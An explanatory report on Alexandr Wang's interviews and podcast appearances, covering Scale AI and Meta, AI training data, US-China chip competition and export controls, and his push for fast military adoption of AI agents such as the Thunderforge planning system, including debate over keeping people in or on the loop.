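# Alexandr Wang's interviews and podcast appearances on AI: China, data, defense and superintelligence

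## Who Alexandr Wang is and where he has been interviewed

Alexandr Wang is an American technology executive who founded the data company Scale AI in 2016 and has led Meta's AI work since June 2025. The son of physicists, he grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, a town built around government research, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Alexandr Wang* (2026). At MIT he studied AI and tried to train image-recognition programs. He told the podcast No Priors that these programs depended heavily on their data, and that he saw companies working on algorithms and chips but nobody working on data. He left MIT at 19 and started Scale with Lucy Guo, who left in 2018 after disagreements with him. By 24 he was the world's youngest self-made billionaire, according to TIME's *Former Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang on AI’s Potential and Its ‘Deficiencies’*.

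Meta's Llama 4 models met a lukewarm reception in April 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began looking for advice. Meta was already an investor in Scale and one of its biggest customers. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes the phone call that followed and the long memo Wang sent two days later on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. On 12 June Wang announced that he was leaving for Meta, which was paying $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. *Self-made billionaire college dropout Alexandr Wang signs $14.3 billion deal* (Paoli, 2025) reported that the deal valued Scale at $29 billion, more than double its valuation a year earlier. Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, according to *Alexandr Wang谈创业管理* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese site DoNews. Wang kept a seat on Scale's board, and Jason Droege, its strategy chief, took over as chief executive.

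The appointment surprised some people. The business magazine Fortune pointed out that Meta had picked an entrepreneur rather than a computer scientist, and that his company did not build large language models, the systems behind chatbots. According to 杨's summary of an October 2026 interview, Wang doesn't claim to be an AI researcher or a product designer, and he treats his job at Meta as recruiting people who are. His authority on technical questions comes from having sold to most of the large AI laboratories and now managing one.

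### What his employers sold

Scale's first customers were carmakers. Self-driving cars use cameras and lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, and people have to label objects in the recordings so that a computer can learn to find them. Scale sold that work to General Motors and Toyota, among others. Wang said on No Priors that around 2019 and 2020 Scale added the US government as a customer, mostly for satellite and other overhead imagery, and began experiments with OpenAI on GPT-2, an early language model. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, much of the company's effort went into data for chatbots. On the same podcast, Wang named OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among the developers Scale worked with. In a December 2023 statement to a Senate forum on AI and national security, he wrote that he had made it part of Scale's mission to support the United States and its allies in adopting AI.

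More than 240,000 contract workers did much of the labor. TIME reported that some faced delayed, reduced or canceled payments. Guo said these payment problems were one of the things she and Wang clashed over. Scale has said that late payments are exceedingly rare.

Wang regularly talks about the need for better data and for faster military adoption of AI. Until June 2025, both needs were also sources of demand for Scale's products. He could see what rival laboratories were ordering, as few outsiders could. That makes him worth listening to on data, but it also means that his word alone can't settle how scarce good data was.

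At Meta his commercial interest is different. The company depends on advertising and is trying to add a business in AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Its agent, Muse, launched in the United States on 8 September 2026 and passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. Muse Wonder, the first model from Wang's laboratory that Meta ranks with the best in the industry, followed on 12 October. Witman puts Meta's expected capital spending for 2026 at $130 billion to $145 billion, nearly double the year before, and quotes Wang recalling a warning from Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms." Wang now talks about the benefits of a personal agent, the product Meta needs to justify that spending.

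The deal weakened Scale's claim to serve the whole industry. Google and OpenAI were reportedly cutting ties with it by late June 2025, according to TIME. Meta, Wang's employer, owns nearly half of Scale, so it still gains if AI developers keep buying data.

### The ideas behind the interviews

Wang attributes progress in AI to three inputs: compute, data and algorithms. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, a podcast on China and technology, opened the episode *Scale’s Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race* with the same three.

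A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the prediction would have been closer. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The text is the data. Compute is the computing power used for training, which comes from chips, data centers and electricity. The algorithms are the design of the model and the rules for adjusting its numbers. One input can partly replace another. For example, a better algorithm may reach the same result with fewer chips.

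This first phase, pre-training, uses mostly text from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but is poor at doing what a user asks. The second phase, post-training, uses expert examples, feedback and practice tasks to make the model useful. For example, a mathematician might write out a proof step by step for the model to imitate, or raters might compare two of the model's answers so that training can push it toward the kind they prefer. Engineers call training on such comparisons reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Scale and OpenAI were trying it out on GPT-2. At Meta, Wang has described the whole sequence as a production line that takes several months: build the technical systems, prepare the data, pre-train, then post-train. That description comes from the Chinese translation of his interview with the podcaster David Senra in 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr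 Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026).

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips, or access to them, for China and other countries. They limit compute, which is easier to stop at a border than algorithms or data because chips are physical goods from a handful of manufacturers. Algorithms spread through published papers and people who change jobs, and data can be copied.

In this report, superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than people in nearly every field, but usage varies. Fortune (2025) called the term "ill-defined" and said it usually means a system that could surpass the collective intelligence of humanity. TIME described Wang's task at Meta as building "smarter-than-human AI," which is a much lower bar. Two people who predict superintelligence for the same year may therefore be predicting different things. Meta also has its own term, personal superintelligence, for its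 aim of giving each person a very capable agent.

One route to superintelligence would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. Of the three inputs, the AI would improve the algorithms and perhaps make some of the data. It would still need chips and electricity, so the cycle's speed would depend partly on compute.

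### The appearances

Three of Wang's best-known interviews came out within ten days in June 2025. Shortform's *#208 Alexandr Wang* dates his episode with Shawn Ryan to 12 June, the day he stepped down as Scale's chief executive, though the show's own page, *SRS #208 Alexandr Wang*, still describes him in that role. On 18 June the startup accelerator Y Combinator, whose program Scale went through in 2016, released an episode with him on its podcast Lightcone. The hosts had recorded it earlier, according to the introduction in Y Combinator's *Alexandr Wang* (2025). The TIME interview appeared on 22 June but took place in April. All three belong with his years at Scale, although two were published after he stepped down.

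He gave fewer long interviews in his first year at Meta. John Coogan and Jordi Hays interviewed him about his first 60 days there on their streamed technology show, TBPN, and Fortune covered the interview. In May 2026, journalist Ashlee Vance's podcast, Core Memory, described him as having "basically been in hiding" since the move. The episode, *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), was his first interview about Muse Spark, a model Meta had released the month before. He spoke at Y Combinator's AI Startup School that summer, then appeared on two long podcasts on consecutive days in October. One of these episodes, *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), came out on the day the model launched. Zuckerberg sat beside him, which made candor about Meta's weaknesses less likely.

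Hosts differ a good deal in how well they can challenge him. Gregory Allen, who interviewed him at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute, used to work at the Pentagon (The National, 2025). Schneider knows China and chips well, but he told Wang that he was the show's first guest on data and asked for "the 101." Sarah Guo of No Priors is a venture capitalist who knows AI, but she is also an old friend, and Scale began in her pool house. Theo Von is a comedian, Ryan is a former Navy SEAL, and Senra studies the lives of company founders. These three reach people who wouldn't read a policy transcript, but they are less likely to catch a doubtful figure about Chinese chips.

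The appearances also differ in length. A television interview lasts a few minutes, so Wang can make a claim but seldom has time to explain its basis. Von's interview with him on This Past Weekend, *AI CEO Alexandr Wang* (2025), is listed at 129 minutes, and the last chapter of Wang's Cheeky Pint interview starts more than two hours in. He has also given set speeches without questions, such as a talk that TED lists at just under ten minutes.

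The best sources for Wang's exact words are CSIS's official transcript, *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), and the transcripts that ChinaTalk and Cheeky Pint publish of their own interviews. TIME condensed and edited its conversation. The source for his January 2025 interview at Davos is CNBC's article, which Newsio (2025) reposted. The Singju Post has unofficial transcripts of the two speeches, *War, AI and the New Global Arms Race* and *Alexandr Wang’s Remarks @ AI Impact Summit (Transcript)* (2026). The No Priors transcript is machine-made and turns "generative AI" into "gender BI"; Lightcone's has similar errors. Anything quoted in English from the Chinese version of the Senra interview has been translated twice.

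Wang has also discussed defense at events. He appeared on a panel with the head of the weapons company Anduril in Fortune's *Brainstorm A.I. 2022* (2022), and The National (2025) reported on his session at the AI+ Expo, a technology conference in Washington. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a conversation with him about data in *Unlocking AI's Future* (George and Wang, 2024).

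| Date | Program and host | Format | His job | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Fortune Brainstorm AI, Michal Lev-Ram | Panel | Scale | AI and defense |
| 2023 | TED | Talk, 10 minutes | Scale | AI in war |
| 2024 | No Priors, Sarah Guo | Podcast | Scale | Scale's history, expert data, testing |
| 2024 | ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider | Podcast | Scale | Data, China, espionage |
| 24 September 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, David George | Conversation | Scale | Data, leadership |
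| 23 January 2025 | CNBC at Davos | Television | Scale | DeepSeek, chips, China |
| 18 February 2025 | This Past Weekend, Theo Von | Podcast, 129 minutes | Scale | Leaving MIT, jobs, daily life |
| 1 May 2025 | CSIS, Gregory Allen | Public interview | Scale | US leadership, military AI |
| 4 June 2025 | AI+ Expo, Washington | Stage discussion | Scale | National security data |
| 12 June 2025 | Shawn Ryan Show, Shawn Ryan | Podcast | Scale | China, war, chips, power |
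| 18 June 2025 | Lightcone, Y Combinator | Podcast | Scale when recorded | Building Scale, agents, China |
| 22 June 2025 | TIME, Harry Booth | Edited interview | Scale when interviewed | Leadership, agents, data work |
| 2025 | TBPN, John Coogan and Jordi Hays | Streamed show | Meta | New laboratory, coding |
| 19 February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit | Keynote, 15 minutes | Meta | Personal superintelligence, India |
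| 13 May 2026 | Core Memory, Ashlee Vance | Podcast, 83 minutes | Meta | Muse Spark, recruiting, rivals |
| Summer 2026 | Y Combinator AI Startup School | Conference appearance | Meta | AI and startups |
| 11 October 2026 | David Senra | Podcast | Meta | Muse, management, the Scale deal |
| 12 October 2026 | Cheeky Pint, John Collison | Podcast, over two hours | Meta | Muse Wonder, spending, agents |

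## China, chips and data: who is ahead and why

Wang argues that the AI race between the United States and China depends on compute, algorithms and data. At CSIS in May 2025 he called it "a three-variable equation" and said Americans had oversimplified it by assuming that whoever wins on compute wins overall. As evidence he cited two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Both had much less compute than their American rivals, yet he judged their models to be level with the best American ones. If he was right, algorithms or data must have made up the difference.

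### How he has scored China

In 2024 Wang was confident about the American position. He told ChinaTalk that the best Chinese models were "basically carbon copies of American models" and that an American lead in algorithms was the default outcome. He assumed that each doubling of spending on compute would bring China less improvement than it brought the United States. He also expected the United States to have an advantage in expert data if its laboratories could keep their secrets, because the world's best specialists wanted to move there.

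By January 2025, Wang had changed his mind about the models. DeepSeek had released one at Christmas and then a second, R1, which works through a problem at length before answering. Scale had just published Humanity's Last Exam, a test made up of the hardest questions professors could write from their recent research. No model scored above 10%. Wang told CNBC at Davos that DeepSeek's model was the top performer or "roughly on par with the best American models," according to a transcript by GoTranscript. He based this on a single test made by his own company. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley’s Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025) reported that in the same week Ruth Porat, the president of Google's parent company, Alphabet, put the United States "probably a year-plus ahead."

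On Theo Von's podcast in February, he said the United States led on compute, China led on data, and the two were level on algorithms. At CSIS in May, he called DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models "world-class." In about a year, he had moved algorithms from an American lead to a tie, and data from an American strength to a Chinese one. R1 was a good reason to change his view on algorithms, but his change on data is harder to explain. He said at CSIS that China has a more "orchestrated" data economy. He had also told ChinaTalk that China was unlikely to have America's lawsuits over training data, and that it had used "data factories," where citizens labeled material for facial recognition and self-driving cars. But he knew about those factories in 2024, when he was still counting on American experts.

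Later estimates suggest that "on par" was too generous to China. In *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a mid-2026 podcast episode from the Council on Foreign Relations, ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider said China had been 18 months behind after ChatGPT's release, then nine, then 12, and was now perhaps six. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive also put China just months behind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026).

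### The data wall

Wang's argument about data starts with the "data wall", the limited supply of internet text for pre-training. He told ChinaTalk that by 2024 developers had used almost all of this text. People had taken decades to write it and were adding to it only slowly.

Wang said that nobody had yet pre-trained a model that massively outperformed GPT-4, which OpenAI first trained in 2022. Developers had still improved their models, mainly through post-training. Better post-training had made GPT-3.5, an older model, stronger than GPT-4 had been at its release. Some researchers thought that post-training only brings out abilities a model already has, while others thought it could take GPT-4 much of the way to human-level AI. Wang believed that the evidence so far favored the second view.

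Post-training has its own data shortage, however. Wang gave the example of a financial analyst. A developer can get the analyst's spreadsheets, but nobody recorded the thinking behind them, and a model needs examples of that thinking to learn the job. He calls this missing material "frontier data", which includes experts' reasoning, the steps an agent takes through a task, and difficult code, mathematics and science.

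One way to get more data is to pay experts to write it in bulk. Another is to use synthetic data, which a model generates. Wang thought synthetic data was useful but called it "a one-time bump." A developer might triple the size of a dataset that way, but the new examples would rework the same information, and further rounds would add little. He had more hope for practice environments, game-like settings in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Each attempt produces experience that was not in the original data. But he saw "no free lunch" there either, because experts have to build the environments.

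### Data dominance and the data reserve

Wang's remedy was for the government to treat data as a strategic asset. In testimony to a House committee in spring 2025, he called for data dominance, which he explained at CSIS as having "more and better and more relevant data than your adversaries." He said this would come from feedback loops, in which an organization uses an AI system, records where it succeeds and fails, and trains the next version on the results, as self-driving car companies do.

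He also proposed a national AI data reserve. He gave few details at CSIS, where Gregory Allen compared it to the national petroleum reserve, but he had described an earlier version more specifically on ChinaTalk. Scientists with PhDs would volunteer their expertise to a national repository, and the leading laboratories and universities could train on what they produced. If very powerful AI seemed close, the government might draft some of that expertise. Wang thought this would also let academics contribute without huge numbers of chips.

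Both ideas would have created demand for what Scale sold. Scale called its business a "data foundry," and on ChinaTalk Wang said the country probably needed a "frontier data foundry." The reserve would have needed someone to recruit experts, set their tasks and check their answers, which was Scale's business. Wang had made a similar case at a summit Scale organized for government officials, warning that the United States could lose its edge in data, the "ammunition" for AI, according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO says US risks losing AI ammunition edge to China*. In his defense, Wang said Scale could have grown more easily by sticking to private customers.

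Wang said at Davos that the industry had "sort of run out of publicly available data," but progress has continued since. In mid-2026 the three leading American laboratories all released new models within a month, according to CFR. Part of the solution was the one Wang had favored. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by having it practice on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check. This needs less expert labor than he suggested, because nobody has to write out the reasoning. There is still a market for expert data, though. Schneider mentioned Mercor, which pays specialists to produce it.

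Data dominance has held up less well. Schneider now expects data and algorithms to even out between the two countries, since China has plenty of its own PhDs to pay. Chinese laboratories can also use distillation, training one model on another's answers. The investor Gavin Baker argued that DeepSeek probably could not have trained R1 without access to OpenAI's models (McKenna, 2025, *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*). Schneider says that by mid-2026 senior US officials were also accusing the developer of Kimi, another Chinese model, of distillation. If a rival can get much of the value of expert data by questioning the model trained on it, having more of that data gives only a temporary advantage.

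### The Huawei arithmetic

Wang told ChinaTalk that the United States should worry about China's chip industry once Nvidia was making only about three times as many AI chips as Huawei. In 2024, he said, Nvidia was making about a million a quarter and Huawei about 100,000, a ratio of 10 to 1. Huawei's chip, the Ascend 910B, was about 80% as good as Nvidia's, so Nvidia's lead was 12.5 to 1 after adjusting for quality, but Wang's threshold doesn't include that adjustment.

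It is now close to that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. But Nvidia's chips have improved much faster. Epoch AI converts both companies' output into equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, and gets 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. The table compares Wang's quarterly figures, multiplied by four, with Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 and 2026.

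| Year | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Ratio in chips | Ratio in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (Wang) | 400,000 | 4 million | 10 to 1 | 12.5 to 1 |
| 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5.6 to 1 | no figure |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 to 1 | 26 to 1 |

Wang's 80% figure probably overrated Huawei's 910B, making Nvidia's lead in computing power seem to have doubled. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* rates the 910B at a third of an H100. With that rating, Wang's production numbers put Nvidia's lead at about 30 to 1 in 2024, so its lead in computing power has barely changed since then, while its lead in number of chips has shrunk by more than half.

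Huawei also reached 1.5 million chips mostly by using slower or foreign memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle, and China makes little of it. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory instead. Another 430,000 depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on that alone, its computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Wang's threshold would be a better warning if it measured computing power instead of the number of chips.

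Huawei's output is also only part of the computing power China can use. Schneider counts all the chips and cloud computing available to China and finds that the rest of the world has 10 to 13 times as much.

### Trading electricity for computing

At CSIS, Wang cited an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that Huawei's newest system had about twice the computing power of Nvidia's leading one but used about five times the electricity, or 2.5 times as much per unit of computing. He called this "almost a perfect trade" for China. China's generating capacity was climbing steeply, partly because it kept its coal plants open, while America's was roughly flat because new green power was mostly replacing fossil fuels. He had told ChinaTalk that China added as much power in a decade as the entire US grid supplies, and that power, rather than chips, would be the real bottleneck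 in the medium term. He considered more American energy production a prerequisite for winning.

His power figure was about right. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* puts the power consumption of Huawei's system at nearly four times that of Nvidia's equivalent. But he didn't mention that Huawei's system also needs more than five times as many chips (384 versus 72) to get twice the computing. Huawei lacks the memory for those chips. Cheap electricity lets China run inefficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of them.

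### Did DeepSeek have 50,000 H100s?

"My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," Wang told CNBC at Davos. He added that the company could not talk about them because US export controls banned their sale to China. He didn't say where the number came from. Elon Musk spread the claim by replying "Obviously" to a clip of the interview, but he offered no evidence.

DeepSeek, by contrast, said it had only older A100s and H800s, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with the US rules. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" describes using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model it released at Christmas and later built R1 on. Nvidia said at the time that DeepSeek's computing complied fully with the controls.

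DeepSeek gave the number of chips used in one training run, while Wang was counting all the chips the company had. Baker pointed out that DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of under $6 million left out its earlier research and experiments, and argued that only a laboratory with much larger clusters could manage such a cheap run. DeepSeek could therefore have told the truth about the run and still owned tens of thousands of other chips.

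An estimate that SemiAnalysis published about a week after Wang's interview helps to explain his number. It said DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, but that only about 10,000 of them were H100s. The rest were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market and could sell there legally for a time. Wang was probably roughly right about the total but mostly wrong about the type of chip, and the type was what made his remark an accusation of breaking the law.

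US officials have since made related accusations without confirming his figure. A senior State Department official said DeepSeek had tried to get around the controls to obtain H100s, and officials described shell companies in Southeast Asia, according to Notebookcheck. In January 2026, however, John Moolenaar, the head of the House China committee, cited Nvidia's own records in a letter about how DeepSeek got such good performance from H800s, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). The letter supports DeepSeek's account of R1. The following month a senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained a newer model on Blackwells, then Nvidia's most advanced chips, but would not say how the government knew, according to Citizen Digital's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. If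 true, this makes Wang's general suspicion more believable, but it concerns a different chip and a different model.

Wang has also used DeepSeek in two arguments that are in tension. In January he said that Chinese laboratories had more H100s than people thought, and in May that they had matched American models with "many fewer computational resources." Both can be true, since American laboratories had even more chips. But DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence about algorithms and data if it had many chips.

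### Whether the export controls work

Wang said at Davos that the controls would limit Chinese labs from then on. By May he was more guarded, calling the subject complicated and questioning how much leverage compute gave the United States if Huawei could get more performance by using more electricity.

Supporters of the export controls can point to Huawei's production troubles. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls, which limit the number and quality of its chips by restricting high-bandwidth memory and the machines that print the smallest circuits. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should remain.

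The case against export controls is that they give Huawei customers. Epoch AI partly agrees, saying that Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips find the faults in its software, and that their feedback could help Huawei improve faster than its specifications suggest. Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026 as Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to zero, according to Tom's Hardware.

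Some restricted chips also reach China despite the controls. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced Nvidia chips that got there through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen. In a March 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Cotton quoted Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, who feared that the smuggling his agency catches is "just the tip of the iceberg."

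In 2026 Washington both loosened and tightened its rules on chip sales to Chinese firms. In January the Commerce Department began to consider sales of the H200, a stronger successor to the H100, case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Six weeks later Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported. In May the department moved to close a gap that may have let companies ship Nvidia's newest chips to Chinese firms outside China, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026).

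Congress may now go further. At a hearing on 3 December, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China (McGuire 2026, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). The same day, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026). The main one would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Beijing had already denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Some American critics, by contrast, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" that China can exploit (Scissors and Wong 2026, *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity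 for Congress*).

Both sides can point to evidence, since China's best models are only about six months behind but its compute is a tenth of everyone else's or less. Schneider says this is possible because training a model takes far less compute than serving it to many users. A Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips to train a strong model, but the country can't run AI on anything like the American scale. On this evidence, Wang was right that compute alone doesn't decide whose models are best. Compute matters more for how much AI a country can use, and the controls seem to be working in that respect. Schneider expects the compute gap to last at least another five years, because chip factories and the machines inside them are slow to build and easy to count.

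## Why he wants the military and government to adopt AI fast

Wang thinks that leading in AI does little for American security unless the armed forces use it. He told ChinaTalk in 2024 that AI "almost certainly is" a military technology. He said very powerful systems could hack better than any person, run swarms of drones and give commanders a full picture of a battlefield. He expected businesses to adopt AI fairly quickly because their competitors would force them to. National security agencies don't feel that pressure, and he blamed their slowness on fear of risk and a tedious cycle of budgeting, procurement and lobbying Congress. He doubted that anything short of a crisis would change this.

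Wang said at CSIS that the Chinese Communist Party had been describing a long-term plan to win on AI since 2017 or 2018. The plan treats AI as a "leapfrog" technology, meaning that China could overtake Western forces by investing more heavily in AI than the West does. According to Shortform, he said on Shawn Ryan's podcast that China has a single plan joining civilian and military technology, while the American effort is split among competing companies.

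Wang wants fast adoption because he thinks whoever deploys a system first starts improving it first, through the feedback loops behind his idea of data dominance. He told CSIS that these loops might produce a "winner-take-all sort of dynamic." The argument is weaker for war plans, which rarely or never meet a real enemy, than for self-driving cars, which get corrections all day. Exercises and simulations can only test a plan against someone's idea of the enemy. The argument is stronger for routine work such as reading satellite images, where an analyst can soon check the answer. Stanley (2026), in testimony on the Pentagon's AI office, told a House committee that the department has operational data and live test environments that no company can replicate.

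### The 81 Chinese contracts

Wang argued that China was already adopting AI, telling CSIS that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) "had over 81 contracts" with AI companies in 2024. Shortform's *#208 Alex Wang* (2025) reports that he told Ryan the number was 80.

The closest match in print is in Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), which counts 81 Chinese projects that used large language models in government applications in the first half of 2024. The passage doesn't say whether any were for the PLA, though some may have been. Since the number and the year are the same, Wang probably presented a count of government projects as a count of military contracts.

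His broader claim doesn't depend on it. The same document describes Chinese experiments with DeepSeek's models in wargaming, battle planning and logistics, though this account also comes from a company that sells to the Pentagon.

### Taking defense work

In 2018 Google pulled out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to interpret drone and satellite footage. Gregory Allen recalled at CSIS that technology companies then had reason to avoid the military, because it was a terrible customer and their best engineers would quit if they worked with it. Wang said that Scale's investors and employees were skeptical of defense work, and that some employees left over his decision to take it.

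He traced that decision partly to a trip to China that one of his investors organized. Every AI company the group visited was working on facial recognition and surveillance, he said, and "they were very good." He concluded that the link between AI and national security would soon be obvious to everyone, and that the United States would need its best people and companies working on it. He called supporting that work a "moral imperative" and connected it with his childhood in Los Alamos. The trip helps explain his motives, but a tour of surveillance companies is weak evidence of how well China's military uses AI.

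Wang's argument that Scale could have grown more easily with private customers was fair when military work was unpopular, but it has become less convincing. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports that the Pentagon gave Scale a $500 million contract in May 2026 to help sift data and support decisions. That was five times the size of a deal from the previous September, according to the article. Wang had left Scale by then, but Meta owns nearly half of the company.

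At CSIS he asked the Pentagon for three things. He wanted shared cloud, data and model infrastructure, because military programs have to fight for each component, while a startup can plug in whatever services it needs. He wanted officials to make more use of the faster purchasing methods they already had. And he wanted them to start building "hyper-ambitious" AI projects that might deter a rival.

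The Pentagon has since moved toward the fast adoption he wants. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Stanley testified that since July 2025 the AI office had cut the time to award one type of contract from years to as little as 45 days. But Mitchell (2026) reported in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* that some early military uses of AI had fallen short of the hype.

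### Agentic warfare and Thunderforge

Wang wants the military to adopt what he calls agentic warfare, the use of AI agents to speed up planning and operations. He told CSIS that the time today's processes take is a bigger problem than the manual labor they involve. On Ryan's show, he compared the advantage to a chess game in which one side makes several moves for each move its opponent makes.

His main example was Thunderforge, a planning system that grew partly out of wargaming work Scale had done with CSIS. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, asked for proposals in 2024 and in March 2025 chose Scale to lead the project. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) says the prototype combines Scale's agents with Microsoft's language models and software from Anduril. Its first users were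 to be Indo-Pacific Command, which faces China, and European Command, which faces Russia.

Planning a large operation means gathering facts such as where targets are, how ready units are, how much weight a bridge can carry and how many spare parts are in stock. Much of this sits in old computer systems that don't work together, and staff officers spend hundreds of hours assembling it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). They then work through a seven-step process, which Scale AI says can take up to two years for a whole theater of war and ends in a binder that may already be out of date.

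Thunderforge's agents summarize the documents, draft plans and compare possible courses of action. The most ambitious part concerns the fourth step, in which planners test their options in wargames and simulations. The military has hundreds of simulation programs, but only specialists can run most of them, and a run can take days. Scale AI says planners often drop this step first in a crisis. With Thunderforge, a planner types a question in ordinary English. An agent sends it to the right simulator, reads the output and reports back, and other agents can change the variables and run the simulation again.

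People still set the aim, choose among the options and answer for the risk. According to Shortform, Wang said on Ryan's show that the systems deliberately make no recommendations, so that commanders keep their own judgment. But Scale's 2026 document describes agents that run thousands of variations to find the "optimal responses" to an enemy's moves, with planners picking from the results. A commander short of time may find it hard to distinguish those results from a recommendation.

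Bryce Goodman, who ran the program for DIU, warned that a language model might present a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia, and that questioning would reveal no coherent reasoning behind it, according to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. Simulators should catch that error, but they are less useful for catching a mistaken assumption about what the enemy wants, which could make a plan needlessly aggressive.

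*INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (Defense One, 2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command tried some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise that June and planned to use it in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise. In January 2026 Scale still described it as a prototype in testing at both commands. By October *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing material from Breaking Defense, said that it was deployed at both and that planning teams had finished mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups.

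That result needs some caution because the summary credits an unnamed "leading defense research organization" and goes on to promote an e-book by Scale. Mission analysis is only one early step of the seven, yet Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, the advertisement for the e-book, applies the 36% to strategic and operational planning as a whole. Even at face value, the 36% would shorten a ten-day job to six or seven days, whereas Wang had told Ryan that plans would take hours instead of days.

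### Who stays in the loop

Wang's best-known remark about human control at CSIS was about civilian agencies, not war. When Allen asked what they should do with AI, Wang proposed an "agentic government," in which agents would move many government processes from having a person in the loop to having a person on the loop. An official in the loop approves every permit, while one on the loop watches software issue permits and steps in when something looks wrong. If the software wrongly refuses a permit, the applicant can at least appeal. Wang thought the change could make some services a hundred times better, but he didn't say which decisions were suitable.

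Scale has since applied the phrase to commanders, writing in its 2026 document that keeping people in the loop stalls action and that commanders should move "on the loop." It adds that systems may need to run with full autonomy for extended periods where an enemy jams communications. But Scale also writes that the commander still decides, and describes being on the loop as choosing among higher-level courses of action. By the usual definition, a commander who approves each course of action is still in the loop, so Scale is using "on the loop" for both a modest change in staff work and a large transfer of control.

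A final human decision may also protect less than it seems to. During the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a US strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The AI system was Palantir's Maven, not Thunderforge. US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven in the war, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

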